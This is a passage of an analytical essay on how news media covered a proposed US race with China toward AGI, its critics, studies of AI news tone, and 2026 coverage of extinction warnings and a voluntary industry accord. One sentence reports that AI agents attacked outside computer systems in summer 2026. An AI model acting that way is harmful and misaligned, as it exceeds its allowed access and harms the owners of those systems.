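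*Laughable Madness*, published by the AI research institute IIIM on its own site, objected to the comparison with physics. Scientists in the 1940s had a theory of nuclear energy that others had already tested, so the money went into applying it. A Slashdot commenter made the same point in March 2025, adding that "you cannot force theoretical insights". AI companies have since made large advances without such a theory by training larger models and improving their methods, so money can evidently buy progress. The objection still counts against planning AGI as an engineering project with a known end point.

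Lawfare, an online journal on law and national security, published a policy rebuttal in April 2025 arguing that a secret, militarised programme would concentrate power and make the public more suspicious of AI. It also warned that the United States might lose a race that depended on building data centres and power stations, because China is good at large construction projects. Leopold Aschenbrenner had also noted China's advantage in building power stations, but he saw it as a reason for Washington to mobilise rather than to avoid the race.

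Paul Triolo and Alvin Wang Graylin brought the case against racing to larger outlets within two months of the commission's report. Triolo, whom the commission had quoted on chips, is a partner at the consultancy DGA Group. Graylin is an entrepreneur who formerly ran the China operations of a Taiwanese electronics company. WIRED drew on both in *Why 'Beating China' in AI Brings Its Own Risks*, published on 15 January 2025, the week the Biden administration introduced new limits on AI exports. WIRED noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were warning of the need to "beat China", and that the incoming administration might go further. The experts it cited thought officials were ignoring the benefits of collaboration and the danger of unintended consequences.

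The same month, Graylin and Triolo (2025) published *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* in MIT Technology Review. The article opposed the contest as a whole, a broader target than a single state programme. PYMNTS, a news site about payments and business, summarised it in February. Graylin later made the case on a podcast of the Council on Foreign Relations, a leading American foreign policy institute. In the episode, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the host quotes his argument that American strategy may be "over-concentrated on a single dimension of competition".

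Their argument was probably easier to get published than Katzke and Futerman's, because editors could read it as practical advice from people who knew Chinese business and did not have to believe that superintelligence was coming. It was also a weaker answer to Aschenbrenner, who would reply that the dimension America was concentrating on decides everything else.

By then the idea of a race was familiar in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to three beliefs that had become popular in policy circles: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would dominate for good. Combined with existing rivalry, these beliefs led to a strategy of slowing China by restricting chips. Transformer cites Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials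 "came back to China". Reporters who repeated the race story at that time were therefore describing what officials in both parties believed, but the sampled stories did not address whether China was racing.

### What studies of AI news have measured

Studies of far larger collections of AI news have mostly examined its tone and sources, and they offer little direct evidence on how often reporters describe AI as a race between countries.

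Many of the voices in AI coverage seem to come from industry. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) cites an analysis of six mainstream British outlets in which industry led the debate, ahead of academic studies and political speeches, so the coverage often missed concerns about AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites a study of 30 years of coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space given to experts in Britain and the United States. Both findings fit Schmidt's prominence in March 2025, but they don't prove that his fame caused it, because the paper's proposal was also new and alarming.

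*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* also repeats a warning that talk of a race might lead developers to neglect safety. Max Tegmark and other critics had argued the same about governments. The warning is plausible, but counting words in newspapers cannot test a prediction about behaviour.

Studies of the tone of AI coverage disagree somewhat. Most of those reviewed in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found it positive overall. Two reviews differ in how they describe a study of The New York Times from 1986 to 2016. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a move from optimism to more critical reporting, while *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* stresses the optimism and adds that worry about losing control of AI was growing. Both could be right, since coverage can remain optimistic on average while expressing more doubt.

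The most recent study, *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), used computational methods to infer the lessons of 12,924 news stories published since 2022 in North America, the Middle East, China and India. North American stories put more weight on caution than on innovation or collaboration, and did so more strongly than stories from the other regions.

Early coverage of the commission included little about the programme's risks, which seems to conflict with this finding. But the study covers every kind of AI story, including those about jobs, privacy and fraud, so nine stories about one proposal could easily differ from the average. "Caution" is also a broad lesson that includes warnings that China may reach AGI first, which would encourage the US to hurry.

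Chinese state media have taken the opposite tone. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a content analysis of state-aligned outlets that found steady optimism and national pride, with almost no discussion of risk. This is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders think, because state media may not report the government's private concerns. Lovely found signs of high-level concern about AI safety in a Communist Party document.

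### Autumn 2026

In September 2026 people inside the leading companies were raising the alarm, so reporters no longer had to look for a critic. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) followed posts by Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, who wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Axios said that AI researchers had shaken the world by acknowledging that AI might kill off humanity within a decade, and that such warnings were "breaking into the mainstream".

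The press had reported the warning by May 2023, when one headline on the Center for AI Safety's list of press coverage read "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". Axios attributed the change to AI having become more powerful and more embedded in people's lives. The summer's incidents, in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems, had also given reporters actual events to cover. In November 2024, loss of control was still hypothetical, and the news was about a proposal to beat China.

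Amodei's call for a slower pace that month gave reporters a direct question to ask politicians. A reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. Nobody in the 2024 sample had asked a commissioner that question. Some headlines also attributed claims more carefully. When Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord, the Associated Press attributed the news to Trump and put "self-police" in quotation marks.

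News outlets continued to cover the race with China because Amodei and Trump both kept raising it. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article from that autumn, accused executives and officials of using the Chinese threat to excuse an unpopular industry. It cited a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Its clearest example was the investor Kevin O'Leary, who was facing local opposition to a data centre he planned in Utah and told a CNN panel that anyone who wanted China to take the lead should "just stop building data centers".

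The article is less convincing when it treats the threat as only a performance. O'Leary had an obvious interest in making his claims, but the commission's 2026 finding that the Chinese military was seeking advanced Nvidia chips does not depend on his motives. The writer also said the September meeting between Trump and Xi produced little of substance, without mentioning the channel for AI incidents that Washington announced afterward.
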